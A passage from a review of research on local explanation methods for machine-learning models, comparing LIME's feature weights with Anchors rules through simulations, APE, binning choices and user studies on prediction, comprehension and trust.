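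Anchors still did poorly on reviews. Half the reviews were positive, so rules that should hold 95% of the time did only slightly better than a coin toss. This may be because Anchors tests its rules on copies of a review with words blanked out. If the review is full of praise, almost any word passes the test, even one like "film" that is no guide to other reviews. That would also explain why the rules averaged fewer than two words. For tables, where the copies contain values from real rows, the rules held up well on new people.

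In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) used models simple enough that the right explanation is clear. One model labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave the largest weight to "good" and smaller, equal weights to "not" and "bad". Anchors returned only "good". That rule is correct, but Anchors would return the same rule for a model that only checks whether the review contains "good", so a reader can't use it to tell the two models apart.

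Another of their models labels a review positive only if it contains both "not" and "bad" or both "very" and "good". When a review contained each word once, Anchors returned one pair on some runs and the other pair on others. When "very" occurred four times, "good" alone was sometimes the anchor. A copy loses all four occurrences of "very" one time in 16, and even then "not" and "bad" both remain a quarter of the time. The rule "good" therefore has a precision of 0.953, just above the threshold, and whether the search accepts it depends on the random sample. A reader who relied on this rule would expect "The food is good" to be labeled positive, but the model would label it negative.

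These changes from run to run are hard to reconcile with Cesarini and colleagues' finding that both methods were perfectly stable across random seeds. Ties may have been rare among the 50 reviews they used. Their stability scores for weights are also rather lenient, since random weights scored 0.29 to 0.46 when the seed changed and 0.67 to 0.85 when typos or synonyms were added to the text.

Lopardo and Garreau also tested logistic models on three sets of reviews. A word's contribution in these models is its coefficient times its value in the review, so the true ranking of the words is known. They compared the words in each anchor with the same number of words from the top of that ranking, and did the same for LIME. An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical.

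| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

This test also suits LIME, because the model is linear and the task is to rank words. As Lopardo and Garreau point out, an anchor is a small set of words that is enough for the prediction, which need not be the most important ones. But the software highlights words in both cases, so a reader could easily mistake an anchor for a list of the most important words.

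### When a straight line fits the boundary

Delaunay developed APE (Adapted Post-hoc Explanations) to check whether weights or rules would suit a given prediction better. He illustrates how weights can mislead with a point in the crescent data that has the other class on its left, on its right and above it. A linear surrogate centred on the boundary to the left gives the first feature a weight of 0.79, and one centred on the boundary to the right gives it −0.53. Each is reasonable where it was fitted, but a reader who sees only one will be wrong about what happens in the other direction.

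APE works in these steps:

1. It finds the closest input to x that gets a different prediction.
2. It draws a sample around that input, from a region wide enough to include x.
3. It splits the sample into inputs with the same prediction as x and inputs with a different one, and tests whether each group forms a single cluster.
4. It tests whether the groups are cleanly separated, by checking that each point's nearest neighbour has the same prediction.
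5. If both tests succeed, it returns weights. Otherwise it returns a rule, together with one example from each cluster of inputs that get a different prediction.

The fourth step is a shortcut, so some curved boundaries could pass it. For example, two interlocking crescents with a gap between them would pass, although no straight line separates them.

Delaunay tried APE on 12 tabular data sets with five models, explaining 100 predictions for each combination. Linear surrogates were on average 0.124 more accurate where APE judged them suitable. How often it judged them suitable depended mainly on the data. With every model, at most 16% of predictions failed the tests on a data set of Titanic passengers, and at least 99% failed on one called Blood. On the census incomes, the share ranged from 25% to 65%, depending on the model.

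Passing APE's tests doesn't guarantee a good fit. On the census data, the approved surrogates had average scores between 0.33 and 0.68. For text, approval made little difference. Approved surrogates scored at most 0.05 higher than rejected ones, and in two of twelve comparisons the rejected ones fitted better.

The tests were more useful for checking whether the weights identify the right features. Delaunay set half the columns in the data to zero before training the models, so he knew which features each model could use. The linear surrogate's ranking of the features almost matched the true ranking when APE accepted the surrogate, and matched it less well when APE rejected it.

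APE, which chooses between weights and rules for each prediction, raised accuracy by 0.21 on average over always using a linear surrogate. The ability to choose may not explain the gain, because Delaunay compared APE with LIME and Local Surrogate but not with a method that always gives rules. He acknowledges that his results could be read as a case for always using rules.

APE's explanations stay fairly readable. For a woman of 42 travelling first class with three children, whom the model predicted to survive, it gave weights of 0.5 for sex, 0.2 for class and 0.2 for children. For a man of 25 in second class, it gave the rule that men without children died, plus three altered versions of him that the model predicted would survive. This is more to read than an anchor alone, but it also shows which changes would have reversed the prediction.

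### How the bins change the rules

An anchor for tabular data can't express a limit that falls inside a bin, so its quality depends on where the bin edges are. Delaunay compared five ways of setting them. Three don't use the model's predictions: quartiles and deciles put equal shares of the data in each bin, and k-means groups values that lie close together. The entropy method and MDLP (minimum description length binning) place edges where they best separate the predicted classes, and MDLP is also designed to use as few bins as possible.

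The table gives his results for a random forest. The score combines an anchor's precision and coverage, with 1 as the maximum.

| Binning | Titanic: score | Titanic: conditions | Incomes: score | Incomes: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | 0.42 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 6.8 |
| Deciles | 0.33 | 4.7 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| k-means | 0.42 | 4.2 | 0.66 | 9.1 |
| Entropy | 0.42 | 3.5 | 0.66 | 8.8 |
| MDLP | 0.93 | 2.6 | 0.65 | 7.2 |

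MDLP had the best average rank over five data sets and gave the shortest rules on average. On the Titanic data, it scored more than twice as high as quartiles and used about one fewer condition per rule, so the rules were both better and easier to read. On the income data, quartiles did much better. The Titanic figures warrant some caution because they are identical to two decimals for four kinds of model, which is surprising for real data.

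For text, the equivalent choice is what to put in place of a missing word. Delaunay tested this on only ten texts per model. With film reviews, blanking words out gave scores of 0.98 to 1.00, and replacing them with random words of the same part of speech gave 0.35 to 0.52. With tweets, where the model had to predict one of 20 emojis, replacing words gave higher scores (0.56 to 0.85) than blanking them out (0.27 to 0.44).

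He also tried rules that mention absent words. One anchor for a tweet about getting caught in a downpour requires "downpour" to be present and "caring" to be absent. These rules scored 0.82 to 0.95 on the tweets, the best of the three approaches. But they averaged four to nine conditions, depending on the model, which is a lot to read for a single tweet. The comparison is also uneven, because precision and coverage are calculated as shares of the altered copies, and each approach makes different copies.

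### A good average fit can still mislead

All the repairs to LIME so far try to make the surrogate match the model more closely. Koriche and colleagues (2026) found that a closer match on average doesn't always make an explanation more reliable. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their two algorithms, whose surrogates must equal the model at x, but its relevance error was consistently higher. This means that inputs LIME's explanation didn't distinguish from x were more likely to get a different output. The result held when they varied the number of features, the size of the neighbourhood and the number of samples.

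LIME occasionally has higher fidelity because its explanation doesn't match the model's output at x, the case being explained. This mismatch can let it fit the other copies better, so ranking methods by fidelity alone can put the less reliable explanation first.

This repair doesn't lengthen the explanation, because both algorithms stay within a feature limit that the user sets in advance. MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, consistently exceeded the limit in the same tests. Koriche and colleagues justify a low limit with psychological research showing that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can work with only four or five that interact. The seven-condition anchors for the income data are too long by that standard.

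The computation is manageable too. One of the two algorithms can prove that it has found the best fit to its sample, and does so within seconds on small and medium problems, though not on the largest. The other is much faster but works without such a proof, and its relevance error rarely differs from the first's by more than a few hundredths. The explanation is still a list of weights, so to find out whether it covers another borrower, the reader has to add up the weights for that borrower and check whether the total is the same.

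## Experiments in which people predict what the model will do

Unlike the simulated readers in the previous section, real readers forget rules and apply them to the wrong cases. The results of the two main experiments with real readers seem to conflict. In 2018, students predicted models' behavior more precisely with anchors than with LIME. In 2020, LIME clearly helped students on one kind of data, and anchors did not clearly help on any. Much of the conflict comes from how the experiments treated people who weren't sure of the answer.

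### The 2018 experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student worked with the data on incomes and the data on released prisoners, using LIME for one and anchors for the other. They looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new people. They predicted ten more outputs after seeing one explanation, and another ten after two explanations. LIME's lists had at most five weights and the anchors had one to five conditions, so the two kinds of explanation were similar in length.

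The students also predicted the answers of a system that answers questions about photographs. They saw LIME explanations for one photograph and anchors for another, and predicted 20 answers before the explanations and 20 after, choosing from the system's five most common answers. For a photograph of a dog, the one-word anchor "What" revealed that a similar system answered "dog" to nearly every question containing that word, even one about the floor.

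In all these tasks, students were told to predict only when they were very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know". The last two columns below show the approximate shares of all questions that students got right and wrong, based on multiplying human precision by perceived coverage.

| Task | Explanations seen | Human precision | Perceived coverage | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
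| Incomes | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% | 36% |
| | one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28% |
| | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 0% |
| | two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% | 8% |
| | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% | 8% |
| Prisoners | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 53% | 11% |
| | one from LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 1% |
| | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 1% |
| | two from LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 46% | 17% |
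| | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 43% | 2% |
| First photograph | none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 24% | 15% |
| | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 41% | 30% |
| | anchors | 93.0% | 31.9% | 30% | 2% |
| Second photograph | none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 21% | 10% |
| | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 13% |
| | anchors | 98.9% | 27.3% | 27% | 0% |

After seeing one explanation of an income prediction, students with an anchor got 43% of all questions right and none wrong, while students with LIME got 61% right and 28% wrong. The anchor is better if a wrong prediction does at least two thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

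Seeing one anchor didn't help students get more answers right. They got 44% of the income questions right before any explanation and 43% after one anchor, while their wrong answers fell from 36% to zero. On the prisoner data, the share they got right fell from 53% to 24%. A single anchor seems to have taught students to withhold a prediction when they weren't sure.

After seeing a second anchor, the students answered 19 more questions in every 100 on the income data, but got only about 11 of those extra questions right, and their human precision fell slightly below that of the students with LIME. On the prisoner data, the students with LIME also had slightly higher human precision after one explanation, with more than twice the coverage, but their precision fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second. It seems unlikely that more information about the same model would lower precision so much,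 so the choice of which predictions to explain, or chance, probably had a large effect.

The samples were small. If half the students were in each group, 13 people answered 130 questions about incomes after one anchor, and the 100% comes from only 56 answers. The 97.8% for prisoners comes from about 32. Ribeiro and colleagues give no confidence intervals for human precision. Even if the answers were independent, getting all 56 right would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, and answers from the same person aren't independent. The gap between 100% and 68.3% is probably too wide to be luck, but the gap between 89.9% and 87.4% could easily be.

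In the simulations, the average anchor applied to at most 11% of people in the income data, yet students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of people. The researchers may have shown them an unusually broad anchor. Otherwise, the students must have correctly predicted cases it didn't cover, and their accuracy came partly from their own sense of who earns a high salary.

In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, especially with several explanations. The students also answered faster with anchors.

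### What "I don't know" does to the score

Human precision is calculated only from the questions people answer. This favors anchors because each rule applies to few cases, whereas a person given LIME's weights can always add them up and get an answer.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how students would have scored if they had had to answer every question. We can make it by assuming that they would have guessed at random wherever they answered "I don't know", getting half of these questions right for incomes and prisoners and a fifth right for the photographs, where they had five options.

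| Task | Estimated accuracy with LIME | Estimated accuracy with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, one explanation | 66% | 72% |
| Incomes, two explanations | 81% | 73% |
| Prisoners, one explanation | 77% | 62% |
| Prisoners, two explanations | 64% | 71% |
| First photograph | 47% | 43% |
| Second photograph | 51% | 42% |

LIME is ahead in four of the six comparisons, but anchors are ahead in four when the measure is human precision. The lead switches from one method to the other in two comparisons, both on the photographs.

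The estimate probably understates how well students with anchors would do. People who decline to answer often have some idea of the answer, and students with anchors declined far more often, so better guesses would help them more. On the prisoner data, for instance, the same calculation gives 71% for students with no explanation and 62% for students who saw one anchor, and it's hard to believe that seeing an anchor would make their predictions that much worse. Still, these data don't show that students with anchors would do best if everyone had to answer.

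### The 2020 experiment

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal made everyone answer every question, so that very narrow explanations would have no advantage. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models were two neural networks, one predicting incomes and one classifying single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Besides LIME and Anchors, the experiment covered three kinds of explanation: the most similar example from a set of typical cases (a "prototype"), a series of edits that reverses the prediction, and a composite of all four.

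Forward simulation had four steps:

1. The student studied 16 examples with the true answer and the model's prediction, but no explanation.
2. The student predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 measures the effect of the explanations, but it could include some benefit from studying the examples twice, since no group repeated the test without explanations. That benefit is probably small, because accuracy in forward simulation fell slightly with three of the five methods.

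In counterfactual simulation, the student saw an input, its true answer and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. The student then answered the same questions again with an explanation of the original prediction. The alterations changed one to three columns at random in the income data and replaced a few words with related ones in the reviews.

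Hase and Bansal also balanced the questions. Someone who knows nothing about a model can often predict its output by guessing the correct answer, because good models are usually right. The two models in this study were right 81% and 83% of the time, but half the test inputs were ones the model got wrong, so guessing the correct answer would score only 50%. Similarly, half the alterations in counterfactual simulation changed the model's prediction.

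The table gives students' average accuracy before explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Results | Before | Change with LIME | Change with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, both tests | 70.74% | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.67% | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 |
| Forward simulation, both kinds of data | 69.71% | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +0.86 ± 10.48 |
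| Counterfactual simulation, both kinds of data | 63.13% | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |

Only two gains are clearly different from zero, LIME's on the income data and the 9.53 points that prototypes added in counterfactual simulation. LIME's p-value is 0.014, so if LIME had no effect, a change at least this large would occur about 14 times in 1,000. For anchors on the income data, the p-value is 0.234.

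The figure of 11.25 points combines forward and counterfactual simulation, although *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a result for forward simulation. Hase and Bansal grouped their results either by kind of data or by type of test, so they gave no separate figure for forward simulation on incomes. With both kinds of data combined, neither LIME nor anchors produced a clear gain in forward simulation.

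The study doesn't show that LIME is better than anchors either. Their gains on the income data differ by 6 points, and if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the uncertainty in that difference is about plus or minus 12 points. Hase and Bansal also tested five methods on two kinds of data. With ten independent comparisons, there is a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no explanation helped anyone. The composite explanations included LIME's weights, but students who saw them improved by only 0.33 points on the income data. Either the extra material distracted them from the weights, or LIME's gain was partly luck.

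### Where explanations failed, and what students thought of them

One of the film reviews shows how both methods can fail to help a reader predict the model's output. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It labelled the review negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied to the altered version. LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, which suggested that no small edit could reverse the prediction. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after explanations of various kinds, and no method improved accuracy over the level before the explanations.

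LIME worked better on a review that said a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. The model labelled the review positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. The altered review kept the two positive words and replaced "sucks" with the similar "bothers", so a reader could reasonably infer that the label would stay the same. With LIME or a prototype, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

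Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME averaged 5.36 for incomes and 4.78 for reviews, while anchors averaged 4.99 and 3.86. Participants in 2018 had preferred anchors, but the intervals around these averages overlap.

People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether an explanation would help. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, and the range for reviews was almost the same. A modest link is still possible, but researchers can't assume from good ratings alone that an explanation helps people predict the model.

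### Which differences could reverse the result

The results most likely differ because only one of the experiments forced people to answer. In the 2018 experiment, people who saw a single anchor for the income data answered "I don't know" where they would otherwise have been wrong, and the number of right answers stayed about the same. Without the "I don't know" option, this effect would hardly change accuracy, and anchors changed it by only 0.86 points in the forward simulation test. Anchors may therefore have had much the same effect in both experiments, with the difference coming from how answers were scored.

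Balancing the test is less likely to have reversed the order by itself. The 2018 experiment used random test cases, so students could do well by guessing the true answer, whether they used LIME or anchors. Guessing this way also didn't help much with incomes, where students' precision without explanations was only 54.8%. Balancing could still put anchors at a disadvantage, because it fills half the test with the model's mistakes. Many of these probably lie near the decision boundary, where a rule taken from a clear-cut case is less likely to apply.

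Both experiments tested people on different inputs from the ones explained, so this can't explain why their results conflict. The separation matters for other studies because an explanation of the tested input can reveal the answer. LIME's output, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Chen and colleagues trained programs to predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. After 16 training examples, the programs were right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with anchors and 82.3% without explanations. This fits the view that LIME does better when every question needs an answer. But the programs saw explanations of the inputs they were tested on, so the result is weak evidence about people who have to apply an explanation to a new case.

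Small groups make it more likely that the results are due to chance, though they don't favour either method. In Hase and Bansal's 2020 study, some groups had only three complete tests. LIME's result on incomes comes from 179 answers, and the average test supplied 56, so it probably reflects three or four students. One unusually able student could shift the average by several points. The confidence intervals are also unreliable with so few people, because Hase and Bansal estimated them by repeatedly resampling the same students and questions.

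The number of explanations could matter as much as abstention. The students in the 2018 experiment had one or two explanations to apply. Participants in the 2020 forward simulation had 16, which they couldn't consult while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned. It may be easier to condense 16 lists of weights into a general impression, such as that education and marriage push the prediction up, than to memorise 16 separate rules. Neither experiment varied the number of explanations enough to test this.

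Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, propose other causes. They argue that rules are poorly suited to counterfactual questions because a rule implies nothing once one of its conditions fails. The logic is right, but anchors did as well as LIME in counterfactual simulation and fell behind only in forward simulation. A broken rule can even help people answer counterfactual questions, because changes that alter the prediction will usually break the rule. When half of all changes alter the prediction, guessing that it has changed whenever the rule breaks should work better than chance.

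Dorsch and Moll suggest that presentation may explain the difference in forward simulation results. The 2018 experiment clearly labelled the "if" and "then" parts of each rule, while the 2020 experiment used a more technical format. Neither experiment tested whether this mattered. They also suggest that students in the 2020 study coped well with weights because of their technical training, but this can't explain the contrast with 2018, when every participant had studied machine learning.

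### A question that suits weights

LIME has done much better on a narrower counterfactual question. Chen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. They assigned 20 people to each of four groups, which saw LIME, SHAP, another feature-weight explanation called GAM, or no explanation. Everyone practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 without it. The model could differ from case to case, so nobody could succeed by memorising how one model behaved.

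People given LIME explanations were right 69.4% of the time (95% interval ±12.4 points), while those without explanations scored 48.6%, about the same as guessing. SHAP and GAM didn't help, but LIME's advantage was statistically significant. Scores varied more with LIME than in the other groups, which Chen and colleagues attribute to some people never learning how to use the weights.

Answering this question is close to reading off the sign of a LIME weight. The weights were much less useful to students in the 2020 experiment, who had to work out whether several changes together would push the output across a threshold. Chen and colleagues didn't give anchors to this group of crowd workers. Anchors wouldn't have helped them much, because an anchor doesn't show which way the output moves.

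### When readers stretch a rule

People who see anchors don't always predict the model's output with the high precision found in 2018. *REX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) tested ordinary anchors on 19 computer science undergraduates who had studied machine learning but never used explanation methods. The model was a neural network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. For each of five sentences, the students saw the prediction and the explanation, then predicted the model's label for each of ten new sentences or answered "I don't know".

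With ordinary anchors, participants made predictions for 43.9% of the questions (perceived coverage), and 48.3% of those predictions were right (human precision). They got about 21% of all the questions right and 23% wrong, so they would have done as well by tossing a coin for each prediction. For one of the five sentences, human precision was only 18.1%, so the rule misled them.

The rules were fairly sound. Liu and Zhang calculated that anchors for this model had an average precision of 93.5% on similar sentences. But the anchors covered only 5.1% of those sentences, and the students made predictions for more than eight times as many. An ordinary anchor strictly covers only sentences of the same length as the original, because the method tests rules by replacing words, never by adding, removing or reordering them. Students ignored this limit, and in 24.8% of all answers they applied a rule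 when the right response was "I don't know", which is enough to account for all their mistakes.

People's mistakes in predicting the model from anchors are understandable, because the same anchor can accompany opposite outputs. The model predicts "positive" for "He never fails in any exam" and "negative" for a sentence about someone who never attends lectures and so fails his exams. The anchor for both is "never" and "fails", with no indication that the words' positions matter.

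REX, Liu and Zhang's proposed method, adds conditions about position, such as "never" coming directly before "fails". With these rules, the same students reached a human precision of 87.3% and a perceived coverage of 68.8%. The comparison favours REX because the new sentences were made by deleting, swapping and replacing words, the same process REX uses to build its rules. Ordinary anchors had not been tested on such changes beforehand. However, users of text classifiers meet such changes all the time, since real sentences vary in length and word order.

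The option to abstain helps people avoid wrong predictions only if they can tell when a rule stops applying. A table has fixed columns, so a reader can check whether a new person meets the rule's conditions. With text, the rule may have conditions that the reader doesn't see.

### Predicting the truth instead of the model

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested whether anchors help people judge what is true of a person, rather than predict the model's output. Their 300 crowd workers judged, for example, whether a criminal defendant reoffended within two years or whether someone had a high income. A third of them saw only the facts about the person, a third also saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the facts, the prediction and an anchor. Each person judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether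 they were right.

On the income data, people who saw the model's prediction did better than those who didn't, but adding the anchor made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the data about defendants, neither the prediction nor the anchor produced a significant gain. People followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and anchors didn't make them better at this. Of the 100 people who saw only the prediction, 10 were more accurate than the model, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw anchors.

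This doesn't contradict the high human precision found in 2018, because an anchor describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. The model for defendants was wrong in about 31% of cases, and a rule that perfectly describes its behaviour also describes its mistakes. To benefit from the rule, a person would have to know enough about reoffending to recognise when the rule is bad. Many participants may not have used the model at all. Only 34 of the 100 people who saw anchors mentioned relying on the AI when they described how they made their decisions.

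### Work since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of LIME and Anchors in 2025 or 2026 with enough participants to give a conclusive result. The closest recent study, by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, compares feature weights with decision trees, but both describe the whole model rather than individual predictions.

Other researchers have used this method to test different kinds of explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predict how an AI will classify graphs of values over time, guided by a heatmap over the graph. The researchers control how faithful the heatmap is by making it overlap 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that determines the class. The experiments with LIME and Anchors lacked this control, so their scores don't show whether a student who predicted wrongly was given a false explanation or misapplied a true one.

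*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reuses the two rounds of the 2020 experiment, before and after explanations, for language models that explain their own answers in words. Both people and language models make the predictions. Replacing people with language models would make large samples easier to obtain, whereas some earlier experiments had only three students per group. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make these predictions without using the explanations. If a language model predicts the output equally well without an explanation, its predictions can't show whether the explanation would help a person.

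## Experiments in which people answer questions about an explanation

Predicting a model's output takes memory and arithmetic as well as a correct reading of the explanation. A more direct test of understanding is to keep the explanation on the screen and ask people about its content, such as which features affected the output and in which direction. Two studies published in 2025 did this with hundreds of people, most of them without specialist training. The studies disagreed on whether people understand rules or weights better, and most of the disagreement is probably due to their asking different questions.

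### Naming the features

Delaunay ran the first study with Luis Galárraga, Christine Largouët and Niels van Berkel. Half of their 280 crowd workers judged how likely people were to be obese, given their habits and family history, and the other half judged how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend. In both tasks a neural network sorted people into four grades, which for obesity were underweight, healthy, overweight and obese. It was right 78% of the time on obesity and 67% on reoffending.

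The participants formed 14 groups of 20. In each task, one group saw the model's predictions without explanations. Each of the other six groups saw one type of explanation, either as text or as a graphic: weights from LIME, rules from Anchors, or counterfactuals from an algorithm called Growing Fields. A counterfactual names changes to the input that would have altered the prediction.

Each participant worked through four cases, one from each grade. They first made their own judgement, then saw the model's prediction and the explanation. They went through a list of all the features (15 for obesity, 8 for reoffending) and ticked the ones they thought the model had used. Finally, they could revise their judgement.

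Delaunay scored the ticks by precision and recall. Precision here is the share of a participant's ticked features that the explanation also listed, which is unrelated to the precision of a rule. Recall is the share of the listed features that the participant ticked.

In the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with weights, and about 0.3 both with counterfactuals and without explanations. The kind of explanation affected precision in both tasks (p < 0.001), but affected recall only in the obesity task.

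### What a high score means

A participant could score 100% by copying the explanation, even if it was false, because Delaunay compared the features they ticked with those the explanation listed. He did this because he didn't know which features the network used. He had solved that problem in his numerical tests of APE by setting half the columns to zero before training, but he didn't do so in this experiment.

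A participant who is right about the model can also lose marks. In the loan example, the model uses income, debt and credit history, but the anchor includes only income and debt. A participant who correctly ticks all three gets a precision of 67%, while one who copies the anchor gets 100%. The problem is worse for counterfactuals, which list only the features that need to change. Delaunay reports that participants who saw counterfactuals identified the listed features but also ticked others, which he thinks came from their own ideas about what causes obesity.

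The explanations also differed in length. For one person in the obesity data, LIME's explanation included five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. Ticking at random from the 15 features would give an expected precision of 33%, 20% and 13% respectively. Copying the whole explanation and adding two wrong guesses would give 71%, 60% and 50%. Length may therefore account for part of the poor result for counterfactuals. If those lengths were typical, however, feature weights should have had an advantage over rules, but rules still scored much higher.

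The way Delaunay displayed the weights could explain some of that gap. Unlike a rule, his LIME display had an entry called "Other features", which combined the smaller weights and let readers see that more features counted a little. Ticking one of those features was reasonable but lowered the score.

The rules also differed from ordinary anchors in that each condition came with a number for how much it raised the confidence in the prediction. In one example, a family history of obesity gave 50% confidence, adding an age between 23 and 26 raised this to 71%, and adding a lack of exercise raised it to 90%. These numbers work rather like weights, although they depend on the order of the conditions. Delaunay had also improved the way Anchors chose its bins. The study therefore can't show how well people would do with the bare rule that the software prints.

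The result shows that people can identify the features in a rule more exactly than those in a list of weights. This is less trivial than it sounds, since most participants given the other formats didn't identify the features exactly even while looking at the explanation. But the task is closer to a test of reading than of understanding the model. Delaunay himself suggests that asking people to reproduce the model's behaviour on other cases would measure deeper understanding.

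### Text against graphics

LIME usually presents its weights as bars and Anchors its rules as text, so a comparison of the two normally varies both content and format. Delaunay separated content from format by showing every kind of explanation both as graphics and as text. Each graphic had one bar per feature or condition.

In the obesity task, people who read weights or rules as text found more of the listed features than people who saw bars, while the reverse was true for counterfactuals. The effect of format on recall differed significantly between the kinds of explanation (p < 0.01). Format had no detectable effect on precision, and the reoffending task showed no similar pattern.

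Among people who had to reconsider their first judgement, those who saw graphics with bars gained more confidence in their answer than those who saw text, again only in the obesity task (p < 0.01). Delaunay suspects that people assume more work went into a complicated picture. The difference could also be due to chance. He compared text with graphics on nine measures in each task, and this was the only one of the 18 comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. If the format never mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in six chance of at least one p-value below 0.01.

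The kind of explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the three measures of trust: the change in confidence, a questionnaire, and how often people switched to the model's answer. Delaunay's data therefore give little support to his conclusion that explanations increase trust. Rules shown as text did go with better understanding and less trust, and rules shown as bars with worse understanding and more trust. The other 2025 study found a similar tension between understanding and trust and investigated its cause.

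### Six displays of a biased model

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 crowd workers a model that uses age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to give someone a loan. The model was heavily biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data.

Each participant saw seven loan scenarios in one of six displays. Three scenarios were about men, three were about women, and the last showed a man and a woman side by side who were identical except for sex, only one of whom got the loan. Kaufman and colleagues measured comprehension by asking whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards "yes" or "no". They also asked about bias and trust. A higher number means more of the quality being measured.

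| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two SHAP plots show the same numbers in different ways, and ELI5 shows its weights in a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles are graphs that show how the output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

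LIME's display came first in comprehension and Anchors' came last. To isolate the effect of the design, Kaufman and colleagues gave all six displays the same contribution values and the same ordering of features, using SHAP's order as the default. LIME's result therefore reflects how its chart looks, not how faithfully LIME explains the model.

The questions also suited feature weights. About two thirds of LIME's score came from identifying which features pushed the prediction in which direction, and LIME's chart shows this directly. An anchor doesn't show which of its conditions matters most, or whether a feature outside the rule pushes the other way. Ceteris-paribus profiles don't give feature importance either, and they scored almost as badly as anchors.

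In a follow-up experiment, Kaufman and colleagues added explicit numbers for the size and direction of each feature's effect to the ceteris-paribus profiles, and comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations. The missing information therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem. They didn't try the same with Anchors.

The two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest, because they asked people different questions. Delaunay asked which features the model used, which suits rules because a rule is a short list of features. Kaufman and colleagues asked how important features were and in which direction they moved the prediction, which feature weights show directly. Someone choosing between the methods should first decide which of these questions readers will have. For example, a rejected applicant who wants to know what counted against them needs the importance and direction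 of features, which an ordinary anchor doesn't show.

### Why better understanding lowered trust

Kaufman and colleagues found that people who understood the biased model better tended to trust it less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this relationship. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which together amount to 0.63 fewer points of trust per point of comprehension. When the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

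A good explanation of a bad model should have this effect. The relation may not hold for other models, so the researchers tested it by retraining the model to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. With a display designed to be easy to understand, people who saw the fairer model perceived less bias and trusted it more, by 0.44 standard deviations.

Another experiment used the same biased model and changed only the display. One version was as simple as possible, and the other added a graph for each feature when the reader moved the mouse over it. The version with graphs lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, while comprehension hardly changed. A company could presumably make a biased model look better this way without saying anything false.

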